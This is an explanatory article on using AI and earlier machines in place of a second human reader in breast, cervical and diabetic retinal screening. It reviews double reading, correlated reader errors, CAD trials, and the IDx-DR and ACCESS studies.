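# AI in place of the second human reader in cancer and retinal screening

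## Why screening images are read twice, and where software can take a reader's place

Screening programmes offer a test to people who have no symptoms, so that doctors can find a disease while it is still easy to treat. The usual test for breast cancer is a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and the usual test for it is a photograph of the retina. A reader then examines the image and decides whether the person needs further tests. In many programmes two people read the same image, so that one can catch what the other misses. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now read both kinds of image, and health services have begun to use them in place of one of the two readers, or in some cases both.

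Few people who attend screening have the disease. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports 9,656 cancers found at screening among 1,119,191 women in England, or 0.86%. English readers work through mammograms in batches of 30 to 50 women, at an average of two women a minute (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*). At a rate of 0.86%, about seven in ten batches of 40 women contain no cancer that screening will find.

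A reader can wrongly clear a woman who has cancer or wrongly recall a healthy woman for further tests. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Cooper and colleagues put the English programme's sensitivity at about 82% and its specificity at about 97%. Because nearly all the women screened are healthy, recalling even 3% of those without cancer means recalling many women unnecessarily. Of the 45,768 women the programme recalled, 36,112 did not have cancer.

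Sensitivity is the harder of the two to measure, because a woman with a clear mammogram gets no further tests that might show the reader missed a cancer. Researchers therefore count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. In England that means within three years. In their 2014 protocol, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues put the rate at close to 3 per 1,000 women screened, against a target of 2.3. The count is an imperfect measure of misses because it includes cancers that grew after the screen and could not have been found, as well as those a reader overlooked. It also takes years to complete, so studies that record only the cancers found at screening leave it out.

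Finding more cancers does not always benefit patients, because some would never have caused symptoms in the person's lifetime. Finding such disease is called overdiagnosis. Doctors cannot tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so they treat them all. The cancer detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 people screened, is therefore a poor measure of success by itself. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ask that any new method that raises this rate also bring a matching fall in interval cancers.

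### Two readers and an arbiter

In double reading, two trained people each assess the same screening image. In England these are radiologists, or radiographers and breast clinicians with advanced training, and each must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. Each records whether to recall the woman. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration (called consensus in Sweden and Germany), where a third reader or a group decides. Of the 46 English centres in the trial that supplied Cooper and colleagues' data, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. Some centres also sent cases to arbitration when both readers wanted a recall, to lower recall rates.

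Practice differs from country to country. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading, with consensus or arbitration, over single reading. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) describes a Dutch region without arbitration, where a positive reading from either radiologist was enough to recall the woman. In the United States a single reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. An American hospital that adopts AI is therefore usually adding it to a single reader, while a European programme may be using it to replace one of two readers.

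A second opinion is worth less if the person giving it has already seen the first, so some programmes blind the second reader by hiding the first reader's decision. English screening software can do this by showing only the word "Entered", and it did so for 34% of the women whom Cooper and colleagues studied. When the first reader had chosen recall at a woman's first screen, the second reader also chose recall 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision, and 69.8% of the time if they were blinded. When the first reader had cleared the woman, the second reader chose recall in 2.3% of cases, blinded or not. Second readers therefore seem to have copied some of their colleagues' recalls, which kept those disagreements from reaching arbitration.

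The comparison is observational, and part of the gap may come from differences between centres, because first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, even though they had no earlier decision to see. It is still plausible that seeing the first reader's decision influences the second reader. A service that introduces AI must likewise choose whether to show the software's result to its human readers, who may rely on it as they would on a colleague's decision (automation bias).

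Retinal screening divides the work differently. *Diabetic Eye Screening Pathway overviews*, an English NHS document, sets out four levels of grader. A primary grader looks at every set of images. A secondary grader generally then looks at the sets with signs of retinopathy and a fixed percentage of those in which the primary grader saw none. An arbitration grader settles disagreements. If the graders find damage serious enough to need a specialist (referable disease), the official *Diabetic eye screening pathway requirements* call for one more grade from the clinical lead or a senior grader.

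The remaining images that the primary grader judged clear get no second look, so finding any disease in them depends on one person's judgement. The retinal second reader mostly checks positive findings, whereas the second reader of mammograms checks everything. The operational guidance *Diabetic eye screening* allows programmes to skip arbitration when two graders differ only over whether an eye has no retinopathy (grade R0) or early changes (grade R1), and some English programmes do so. Neither grade leads to a referral. Software already plays a small part in human grading. Under the definitions of the *NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme*, graders use a form to select the features they can see, and fixed rules in the grading program turn those features into a grade.

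### What the second reader adds

The CO-OPS trial tested the order in which English readers look at a batch of mammograms, and its records also show what each reader decided before arbitration. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, used one year of those records, covering 805,206 women at 33 centres. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one reader wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration, 4.08% were recalled, which was 5,432 fewer women than if the first readers had decided alone.

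Double reading also found more cancer, with the second reader alone flagging 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers detected. That is one extra cancer for roughly every 1,280 women whose images were read twice. This low yield is a large part of why programmes short of radiologists look first to the second reading when they want to save time.

Of the extra cancers, 30.5% were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk duct, compared with 22.0% of the others. The invasive cancers among them were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm, and were of lower grade with fewer affected lymph nodes. The detection figures alone cannot show whether these were dangerous cancers caught early or whether some were overdiagnosed.

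In the evidence review for its advice, the European Commission (2019) pooled three cohort studies with 235,708 mammograms and estimated 172 interval cancers per 100,000 mammograms with double reading, against 220 with single reading. If that difference is real, at least some of the extra cancers found by double reading would have caused symptoms within a few years. But the three studies followed women for different lengths of time, and much of the evidence in the review comes from X-ray film, which most European programmes have since replaced with digital images. The reviewers also noted that double reading helps more when the readers are not very experienced.

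Whether double reading lowers recalls depends on arbitration. Across 99,013 Dutch screens, Coolen and colleagues found that the second radiologist added 82 cancers to the first radiologist's 616, raising detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000. The second reading also added 612 recalls, and with no arbitration to filter them, the recall rate rose from 3.0% to 3.6%. Double reading raised detection in both countries but lowered recalls only in England, where somebody reviewed the disagreements.

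Both studies took the first reader's decisions from a double-reading service and treated them as what single reading would have produced. Neither observed a programme with only one reader. Coolen and colleagues concede that radiologists might read differently without a second reader. They might become more careful, or recall more women to be safe. Estimates of how a lone human will perform alongside software are uncertain for the same reason if they come from records of readers who knew a colleague would also read the images.

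### Four uses of AI

AI systems for screening are trained on large collections of past images. They give each new image a score, and many also mark suspicious areas. To get a yes or no, a screening programme has to choose an operating point, the score above which the software's output counts as positive. A lower operating point catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. The human checking that remains depends mostly on how the programme uses the score.

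In decision support, the software shows readers its marks or its score while they work, but people still do both readings and make every decision. The readings become less independent because both readers are influenced by the same marks, much as an unblinded second reader is influenced by the first reader's opinion.

In reader replacement, software takes the place of one of the two human readers for every image it can process. One person still reads each image, and if that person and the software disagree, the case normally goes to human arbitration. Images that both clear lose the second human reading they would have had in ordinary double reading. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) also describes a version without arbitration, in which a positive result from either the radiologist or the software leads straight to recall.

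Triage uses the software's score to decide whether two people, one person or nobody reads an image. The mildest form assigns one reader to images with low scores and two to those with high scores. A stronger form clears the lowest-scoring images with no human reading and sends the rest to one or two radiologists. Some designs also recall people automatically if their images score highest. If the software gives a low score to an image with an obvious cancer (a confident error), that score also removes a reader who might have seen the cancer.

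Under autonomous reading, the programme acts on the software's result with no human reading the image. A specialist then examines people with a positive result, but those with a false negative get no further check until symptoms appear or their next screening is due. Sossavi and colleagues left stand-alone AI out of their pooled results because they saw no equivalent in clinical mammography. The United States authorised a stand-alone system for retinal screening in 2018. Triage overlaps with autonomous reading when a programme clears women with low scores without a human reader.

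Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about a million screens to compare AI with conventional reading. Overall detection was about the same, with a ratio of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). The triage designs cut the number of initial readings by 44% to 70% and recalls by 11%. However, the reviewers counted only two of the 13 studies as prospective evaluations or randomised trials. The others mostly applied the software to old images and estimated what would have happened. Such simulations are good for estimating how many readings would be saved, but much weaker for predicting how radiologists would behave, because the radiologists in the records never worked alongside the software.

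Official advice has not settled on one use of AI. The European Commission's guideline group, in its July 2026 version, suggests double reading with AI support over double reading without it, and suggests that programmes not use a single reader supported by AI. It rates the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as very low. AuntMinnieEurope reported in *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* that ten Italian scientific societies have called for using AI to decide which mammograms are read by one radiologist and which by two. Silvia Deandrea, president of the Italian Mammography Screening Group, told Il Sole 24 Ore in *Oncological prevention* that European recommendations had until then placed AI alongside two independent radiologists.

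### The arithmetic of independent errors

Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a replacement reader, because something can still be lost when software takes the place of an equally accurate radiologist.

Suppose that 80 of 10,000 women screened have cancer, and that each of two readers misses 20 of those cancers (25%). If their misses are independent, the second reader also misses a quarter of the 20 that the first one missed, so only 5 cancers go undetected. If they miss the same 20, the second reader finds no additional cancers, even though each reader is as accurate as before.

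Most pairs of readers fall somewhere in between. Write m1 and m2 for the share of cancers that each reader misses, and r for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they are identical. Then:

P(both miss) = m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

The first term is the share of cancers both readers would miss if their misses were independent. The second is the extra overlap from the two readers' tendency to miss the same cancers. With m1 and m2 both at 0.25 and r at 0.4, the sum is 0.0625 + 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0.1375, so both readers would miss 11 of 80 cancers. The table shows this case and some others, all with the same first reader.

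| Second reader | Share of cancers missed alone | r with the first reader | Cancers missed by both, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 25% | 0 | 5 |
| Partly shared misses | 25% | 0.4 | 11 |
| Identical misses | 25% | 1 | 20 |
| Weaker reader, different misses | 30% | 0.1 | 7.6 |
| Stronger reader, similar misses | 20% | 0.6 | 12.3 |

These numbers are invented and describe the position before arbitration, but they show that a second reader's value depends on both how many errors it makes and how those errors differ from the first reader's. If two human readers have r = 0.4, replacing one with a weaker reader whose r is only 0.1 reduces the cancers missed by both from 11 to about 7.6. At r = 0.1, the replacement could miss as many as 46% of cancers and the number missed by both would still be no more than 11. As the last row shows, a replacement that is more accurate than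 the human can leave the pair worse off if it fails on the same images as the first reader.

Cooper and colleagues' counts for blinded reading give a rough upper bound on how far real readers' misses overlap. Interval cancers and those found at screening total 4,123, of which the first readers missed about 26% and the second readers about 22%, close to the figures in the example. Both readers missed at most 768, which puts r at no more than about 0.7. The true value must be lower, since some interval cancers were not visible on the image, and in other cases one reader may have flagged the cancer and been overruled at arbitration. If half of the 768 were not visible at the time, r would be about 0.6, and readers' errors would still be far from independent. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* makes the related point that double reading may matter less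 where radiologists already largely agree.

The CO-OPS trial tried to make two readers' errors less alike. Its designers suspected that attention flags towards the end of a batch, so that two readers who follow the same order are tired for the same women. The trial therefore had some pairs read in opposite orders. Readers instead improved over a batch of about 40 women, recalling fewer women as they went on with no effect on cancer detection, according to *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, a summary of the results by the NIHR, the British public funder of health research. Software doesn't tire, and it was trained on data rather than by the same teachers, so its errors could well differ more from a radiologist's than a colleague's do. This has to be measured for each product, with the people who will work beside it.

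Readers who make different errors also disagree more often, and someone has to settle each disagreement. Take the 9,920 women in the example who do not have cancer, and suppose that each reader wrongly flags 4% of them. With r = 0.4 for these false alarms, the readers disagree about 457 healthy women. With r = 0.1, they disagree about 686. Replacing one reader with software can therefore save half of the first-round readings but use some of the saved time on arbitration, a shift of effort that Sossavi and colleagues warn about. An arbitration panel can also dismiss a correct flag, so a cancer that only one reader flagged may still be missed. In three of the replacement studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the researchers filled in the arbitration result from the old decision or, where there was none, from the second radiologist's reading, so no arbitrator had to weigh a flag from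 software against a colleague's judgement that the image was normal.

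## Earlier machines that stood in for a reader: cervical smears and computer-aided mammography

Machines took over some of the reading in cancer screening long before the current AI systems. In 1998 American regulators allowed a machine to clear some cervical smears without a human reading them. That year they also approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and researchers later tested whether one reader with that software could replace two.

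### Sorting cervical smears

For a cervical smear, or Pap test, a nurse or doctor collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory prepares them on a slide. A trained technician called a cytoscreener searches the whole slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. American rules required laboratories to rescreen only 10% of slides, according to CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*, so most slides depended on one person's reading.

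The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the AutoPap system, made by the American company NeoPath, for quality control in September 1995, and laboratories could use it to rescreen slides that technicians had judged negative. NeoPath then sought approval to run the machine before the human reading. An FDA advisory panel rejected the idea in September 1996, as Citeline's *In Brief* reports, and the company returned with prospective data on about 31,500 slides. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a clinical study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, in which AutoPap produced fewer false negatives and false positives than then-current practice.

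The machine scanned each slide and ranked it by how abnormal it appeared. The FDA's approval of May 1998, listed as *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, let laboratories set aside up to 25% of the slides the machine could process, with no further review. The machine also had to select at least 15% for a second manual review. Out of 1,000 processed slides, up to 250 went unread by a person, at least 150 had two human readings, and the remaining 600 or so had one. Some programmes now triage mammograms in much the same way.

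The approval excluded slides the laboratory had designated high risk, and it required trained staff working under a qualified supervisor. The 25% limit capped the number of slides that went unread, but those slides could still contain disease. Checking whether they did required someone to read the slides the machine would have cleared.

### The MAVARIC trial

A British trial did this a decade later, when Becton Dickinson owned the system and sold it as FocalPoint. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) used samples from 72,837 women screened in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. It randomly assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading only and 48,271 to both manual and automation-assisted reading. In the paired group, the worse of the two results determined the woman's care, so a cancer precursor could be followed up even if only one method detected it.

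The trial tested two products, FocalPoint and Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System. Both selected parts of each slide and showed them on an automated microscope to a cytoscreener, who no longer searched the whole slide. FocalPoint could also label a slide "no further review". The researchers judged both methods by how many cases they found of CIN2+ (precancerous changes of the cervix of grade II or higher, or cancer). Doctors treat the precancerous changes to stop them from developing further.

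Assisted reading found 8% fewer cases of CIN2+ than manual reading (relative sensitivity 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.95). Specificity was slightly higher, but Kitchener and colleagues considered the gain too small to matter clinically. With assistance, cytoscreeners read an estimated 60% to 80% more slides a day, but they found the work more monotonous and preferred manual reading.

In most of the missed cases, the machine had presented the abnormal cells but the cytoscreener had failed to recognise them. People may look less carefully at a few preselected fields than at a slide they search themselves, though the trial did not establish the reason. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against automation because it detected less disease and saved little or no money.

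The researchers were much more positive about the "no further review" label. FocalPoint applied it to 22% of slides, which contained only 3.1% of the detected cases of CIN2+, so disease was about one-seventh as common among these slides as among slides in general. The researchers concluded that the label was very reliable, more so if laboratories used it only for routine screening slides. They thought it could save staff time even if laboratories kept a rapid manual check for quality control.

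MAVARIC could measure these misses because people also read the slides that the machine cleared, but it could not detect disease that both methods missed. The paired group had 707 cases of CIN2+ across both products, so 3.1% of FocalPoint's share comes to at most about 22 women. That is enough to estimate an average miss rate, but far too few to tell how often the machine would clear a slide with an obvious cancer. Current proposals to let AI clear low-risk mammograms without a human reading them face the same difficulty.

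The machine therefore did better on the slides it cleared alone than the human and machine did together on the rest, at least when judged by their intended tasks. Even so, the FDA now defines AI devices for cervical screening as aids that select areas of interest for a human reader.

### How marks differ from a second opinion

In mammography with computer-aided detection (CAD), a human still reads every image. The software marks places on the mammogram that resemble cancer, including microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), masses and distorted tissue. The radiologist usually reads the mammogram first, then looks at the marks and accepts or dismisses each one.

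Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, report that CAD had a sensitivity of 98% to 99% for malignant microcalcifications. But only 15% to 20% of cancers found at screening appear as microcalcifications. For other signs of cancer, CAD's sensitivity was mostly between 75% and 89%, and in some cases as low as 50%. CAD made an average of two false marks per examination, and about 400 for every true one.

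Unlike a human second reader, CAD does not decide whether to recall a woman, so there is no disagreement between readers to arbitrate. If the radiologist dismisses a correct mark, the woman receives a negative result.

The absence of a mark can also affect the reading. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) compared the software's marks with readers' recall decisions. Readers recalled 82% of the women whose cancer the software had marked and 15% of those whose cancer it had not. Much of this gap could arise because obvious cancers are easier for both software and people to find.

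A better test is to have the same people read the same images with and without CAD. Stephen Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms both ways, six months apart. Overall sensitivity hardly changed, at 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it, according to Patient Care Online. But with CAD, the radiologists found more of the masses it had marked and fewer of those it had left unmarked. If they were deferring to the software, as Taplin told HealthDay they may have been, CAD was not an independent check.

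### CADET II: one reader with CAD against two readers

The main trial of CAD as a substitute for a second reader was CADET II, published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). It enrolled 31,057 women at three English screening centres. The researchers randomly assigned them to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Nearly all the women therefore had their mammograms read both ways, so the researchers could compare the two methods directly on the same mammograms.

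| Result in the group with both readings | Double reading | Single reading with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |

Detection was almost identical, but the increase in recalls was statistically significant. The difference of half a percentage point amounts to about 140 more women called back among the 28,204 the researchers could evaluate.

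Azavedo and colleagues report that both methods found 170 of the 227 cancers, so double reading found 29 that single reading with CAD missed, and missed 28 that single reading with CAD found. The researchers saw no significant difference in type or severity between these two groups of tumours. Replacing the second reader with CAD seemed to make little difference to the programme as a whole, but it could decide whether an individual woman's cancer was found at that screen.

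CAD had also marked some cancers that the single reader then cleared. Among 201 cancers for which the researchers knew the location of the marks, the reader recalled 160 women and ignored correct marks in 16 others, according to AuntMinnie. If those marks had counted as a second reader's decision to recall, all 16 cases would have gone to arbitration.

The trial's sensitivity figures are probably too high, because follow-up was incomplete and many cancers that both methods missed would not have been counted. CADET II also had no group with a single reader and no CAD, so it could not show how much of the result was due to the software. In the English records that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed, the first reader alone flagged about 91% of the cancers that double reading found. At that rate, single readers in CADET II would have found about 181 cancers without CAD, compared with the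 198 they found with it. This rough comparison between different studies suggests that CAD, the higher recall rate or the readers' skill made up for most of the detections lost by removing the second reader.

Azavedo and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence for replacing one reader with CAD. They screened 1,049 abstracts, read 53 articles in full and found four studies that met their criteria. They rated CADET II as moderate quality and the other three as low, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to tell whether one reader with CAD was as accurate as two readers.

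The reviewers were cautious about CADET II for several reasons. All its readers had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, so less experienced readers might do worse. The trial used scanned X-ray films just as programmes were moving to digital images. Neither CADET II nor the other three studies compared survival. The reviewers also worried that a radiologist working alone with CAD has no experienced colleague to discuss doubtful cases with.

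### What happened in routine American use

American hospitals adopted CAD before this evidence was available. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, report that radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

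Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that with CAD, 32% more women were recalled and 20% more had a biopsy, with no clear improvement in early detection. The researchers estimated that 156 women without cancer were recalled for each additional cancer diagnosed because of CAD.

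Fenton's team later enlarged the study to 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011). At the 25 centres that adopted CAD, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9% but sensitivity did not change, NEJM Clinician reports. The rise in recalls was much smaller than in the first study.

Both studies used film mammograms, and critics could argue that radiologists were still learning to use CAD, so Lehman and colleagues examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 with or without CAD. CAD was associated with more ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 per 1,000 against 0.9), but not with more invasive cancer. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

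The most worrying result came from 107 radiologists who used CAD only some of the time. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup and could not rule out that radiologists had used CAD more often for difficult cases. But the result fits Taplin's finding that people miss more lesions when the software leaves them unmarked.

### How the trial and the cohorts can both be right

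CADET II, the English trial, compared one reader using CAD with two readers, while the American studies mostly compared one reader using CAD with one reader without it. This does not fully explain their different results. If CAD brings a single reader up to the level of two, that reader should also do better than a single reader without it. The rest of the explanation must lie in the readers and their working conditions.

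American radiologists recalled more than 8% of women before they had CAD, compared with 3.4% under double reading in CADET II. Radiologists who recall that many women have probably already flagged many of the faint abnormalities that CAD would mark. The English readers were more selective, so the software had more to add. They were also experienced, and two colleagues read the same films for nearly every woman in the trial.

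In routine use, radiologists see so many false marks that they may start to ignore them. Lehman and colleagues calculate that if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, an optimistic assumption, it would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Health Imaging's *AJR* quotes researchers who estimated that a radiologist might read several thousand mammograms before finding CAD useful. Early laboratory studies missed this problem because they measured whether the software marked the cancers in a selected set of images, not whether a busy radiologist would act on the marks.

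The American studies never tested CAD as a second reader, so they do not prove that it would have failed in that role in English screening. CADET II could not show that its result would hold up over years of ordinary work. To find out, a programme would have had to introduce CAD, keep counting interval cancers, and compare the results with those of double reading.

### From marks to scores

Older CAD programs generally looked for features that engineers had chosen in advance, such as clusters of bright specks or dense areas with irregular edges. Most current systems use deep neural networks, which learn during training which patterns to treat as signs of cancer. These systems can combine evidence from the whole examination into a score, whereas CAD mainly produced separate marks.

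Software can replace a reader only if it gives the programme a usable yes or no. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* studied 120 selected cases, and CAD put at least one mark on 73 of the 89 mammograms without cancer. If every mark had counted as a vote for recall, 82% of those healthy women would have needed arbitration. When software gives a score, a programme can set a threshold at which the software flags about as many women as a radiologist would. The software's result can then count as a separate opinion, which a radiologist can no longer dismiss alone.

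## IDx-DR: retinal diagnosis in primary care with no human reader

IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. It goes further than CAD or a replacement reader because the patient gets a result without anyone reading the photographs. The FDA authorised it on 11 April 2018. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), this was the agency's first authorisation of an autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Michael Abràmoff of the University of Iowa founded IDx, the company behind the system. The company is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the system as LumineticsCore.

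IDx designed the system for primary care. Doctors advise people with diabetes to have regular eye exams, but fewer than half of American patients keep to the schedule. Patients see their family doctors anyway, but many of these doctors would not feel comfortable judging a retina. With IDx-DR, office staff can do the test during an ordinary visit.

### From camera to result

A member of staff with four hours' training photographs the patient's eyes with a Topcon NW400, a desktop camera that often works without eye drops. The operator takes two pictures of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, then sends all four to a remote server.

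An image-quality algorithm checks whether the pictures show the right area with good enough focus, colour and exposure. If they fail, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the pupils with drops and has three more tries. In the trial that Abràmoff and colleagues report, 64.7% of participants needed only one set of pictures and 23.6% needed drops. A patient whose pictures still fail gets no result and should see an eye specialist, since the cause may be a cataract or even severe retinopathy.

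If the pictures pass, the software takes seconds to return one of two results described by the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018). A positive result means the software has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye-care professional. A negative result means the patient should be screened again in 12 months. The doctor sees no score, so a borderline negative looks the same as a clear one.

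### Detectors for known lesions

IDx gave the software separate detectors for lesions that eye doctors already associate with diabetes, rather than leaving the choice of features to training alone. These lesions include microaneurysms (tiny bulges in small blood vessels), haemorrhages, and exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels). Most of the detectors are neural networks, which IDx trained on more than a million small patches of retina. A separate algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient.

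Abràmoff and colleagues argue that overlapping detectors make the system less sensitive to small changes in an image. They also expect less racial bias, because the same lesions indicate retinopathy in every ethnic group. Their trial found no significant effect of race, ethnicity or sex on accuracy, although it had too few people with disease to rule out modest differences.

This design also limits what the software can find. Diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, can occur without exudates, and a flat photograph then shows little that the detectors can use. Glaucoma and other eye diseases have different signs, which the software does not look for.

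### The pivotal trial

Between January and July 2017, 10 American primary care sites enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. IDx funded the trial and employed Abràmoff. To keep the company from influencing the results, a contractor locked the software beforehand and denied IDx access to it until the data were final.

After the software's test, a certified photographer used a different camera to take a second set of pictures, in stereo pairs to show depth, that covered more than twice as much of the retina. The photographer also made an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the retina's thickness. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs on the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) scale, and the majority grade was used. A patient counted as having more than mild retinopathy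 if at least one eye was graded level 35 or higher or had macular oedema.

Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 had no usable grading from the reading centre and 33 got no result from the software. That left 819 to analyse, of whom 198 had more than mild disease.

| Measure | Result (95% confidence interval) | Preset target | Value the trial had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 85% | 75% |
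| Specificity | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) | 82.5% | 77.5% |

These results come from a statistical model. In raw counts, the software flagged 173 of the 198 people with disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). It produced a result for 96.1% of the people whose images the reading centre could grade. This percentage is called imageability.

Both estimates exceeded their targets, but to pass the formal test, the trial only had to rule out the lower values in the last column. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the true value may be lower than that. If the software had been wrong about all 40 people without a reference grading, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

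An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the trial's lower sensitivity partly to its stricter reference standard. In the laboratory study, experts had graded the same flat images that the software analyzed. The trial's novice operators also took poorer photographs than specialists would have.

Partway through the trial, recruiters began seeking out people with high blood sugar to get enough cases to measure sensitivity. About 24% of the people analysed had more than mild retinopathy, probably a higher share than in an ordinary practice. Of the 581 people with a negative result, 25 (4.3%) had more than mild retinopathy. Where the disease is less common, a negative result is more reliable and a positive result is less reliable.

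### How serious the 25 missed cases were

The software flagged everyone at ETDRS level 43 or higher, including all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced form in which fragile new vessels grow. Of the 25 cases it missed, one had significant macular oedema in the reference photographs. The other 24 therefore had level 35 disease without visible oedema. The American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends more frequent follow-up at that level and reserves immediate evaluation for more severe disease or oedema.

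The OCT scans showed oedema at the centre of the retina in 19 people, and the software had cleared three of them. The reading centre's experts had identified only six of the 19, despite having much better photographs than the software. The published totals imply that the experts also missed the three people the software cleared. Including the OCT results raises the software's misses to four of the 51 people with vision-threatening disease.

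This is reassuring about the average severe case, but there were only 16 proliferative cases. Software that misses 17% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of finding all 16. The published results also don't include scores for the missed cases, so we can't tell whether those scores were close to the operating point or far from it.

### What a negative result replaces

The best argument for IDx-DR, which has 87% sensitivity, is that it often screens patients who would otherwise have skipped the eye appointment. Specialists also miss disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard.

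A patient who would have kept an appointment with an eye specialist may lose something by having the software test instead, because a specialist can notice other diseases. In the trial, the software cleared six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 13 of the 26 with drusen or pigment loss, which can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma, but stress that they did not design the trial to measure this. Where a programme already employs human graders, replacing them with the software removes an existing check, so better access alone is not enough to justify it.

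The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, limits IDx-DR to adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and allows only the Topcon NW400 camera. The system is labelled for stable patients without visual symptoms. According to the labelling, they should not rely on it to detect any other disease and should still see an eye-care provider for glaucoma screening. The company also needs a protocol for deciding when a software change is large enough to require a new FDA submission.

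The agency accepted the risk of false negatives because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screen could still catch it, and because patients should see an eye specialist every year. The second reason is weak for the people IDx-DR was meant to reach, who often skip that appointment.

A later screen helps only if the patient returns and the software gives a different result. In a separate study in the Innolitics copy, operators took ten sets of photographs of each of 24 people, and the software gave the same result all ten times for 23 of them. This consistency is desirable, but it suggests that repeating the test immediately would rarely correct a mistake. A second human reader might catch the mistake at once, while the software may keep missing the disease until it is more obvious.

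### The ACCESS trial and follow-up

Screening saves sight only if people with a positive result then see a specialist. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested whether autonomous AI makes this more likely. Their randomised ACCESS trial, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at an academic diabetes centre. They assigned 81 to an immediate AI test and the other 83 to education about eye disease and a referral to an eye-care provider.

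Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the control group. Much of this difference arose because the study tested the AI group on the spot, while the control group had to make another trip. Still, the result shows that many patients may not go to an examination they are referred for, even when staff explain why it matters.

Of the 25 people with a positive AI result, 16 (64%) saw an eye-care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the control group, but those 25 people had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the control group had been referred for a routine check.

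Measured against a retina specialist's review of its images, the AI had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. It returned positive results for 25 of 81 people, which implies about 10 true positives and 15 false positives. Ten cases are too few to establish that the software rarely misses disease in young people. The FDA had not cleared it for patients aged 21 or under.

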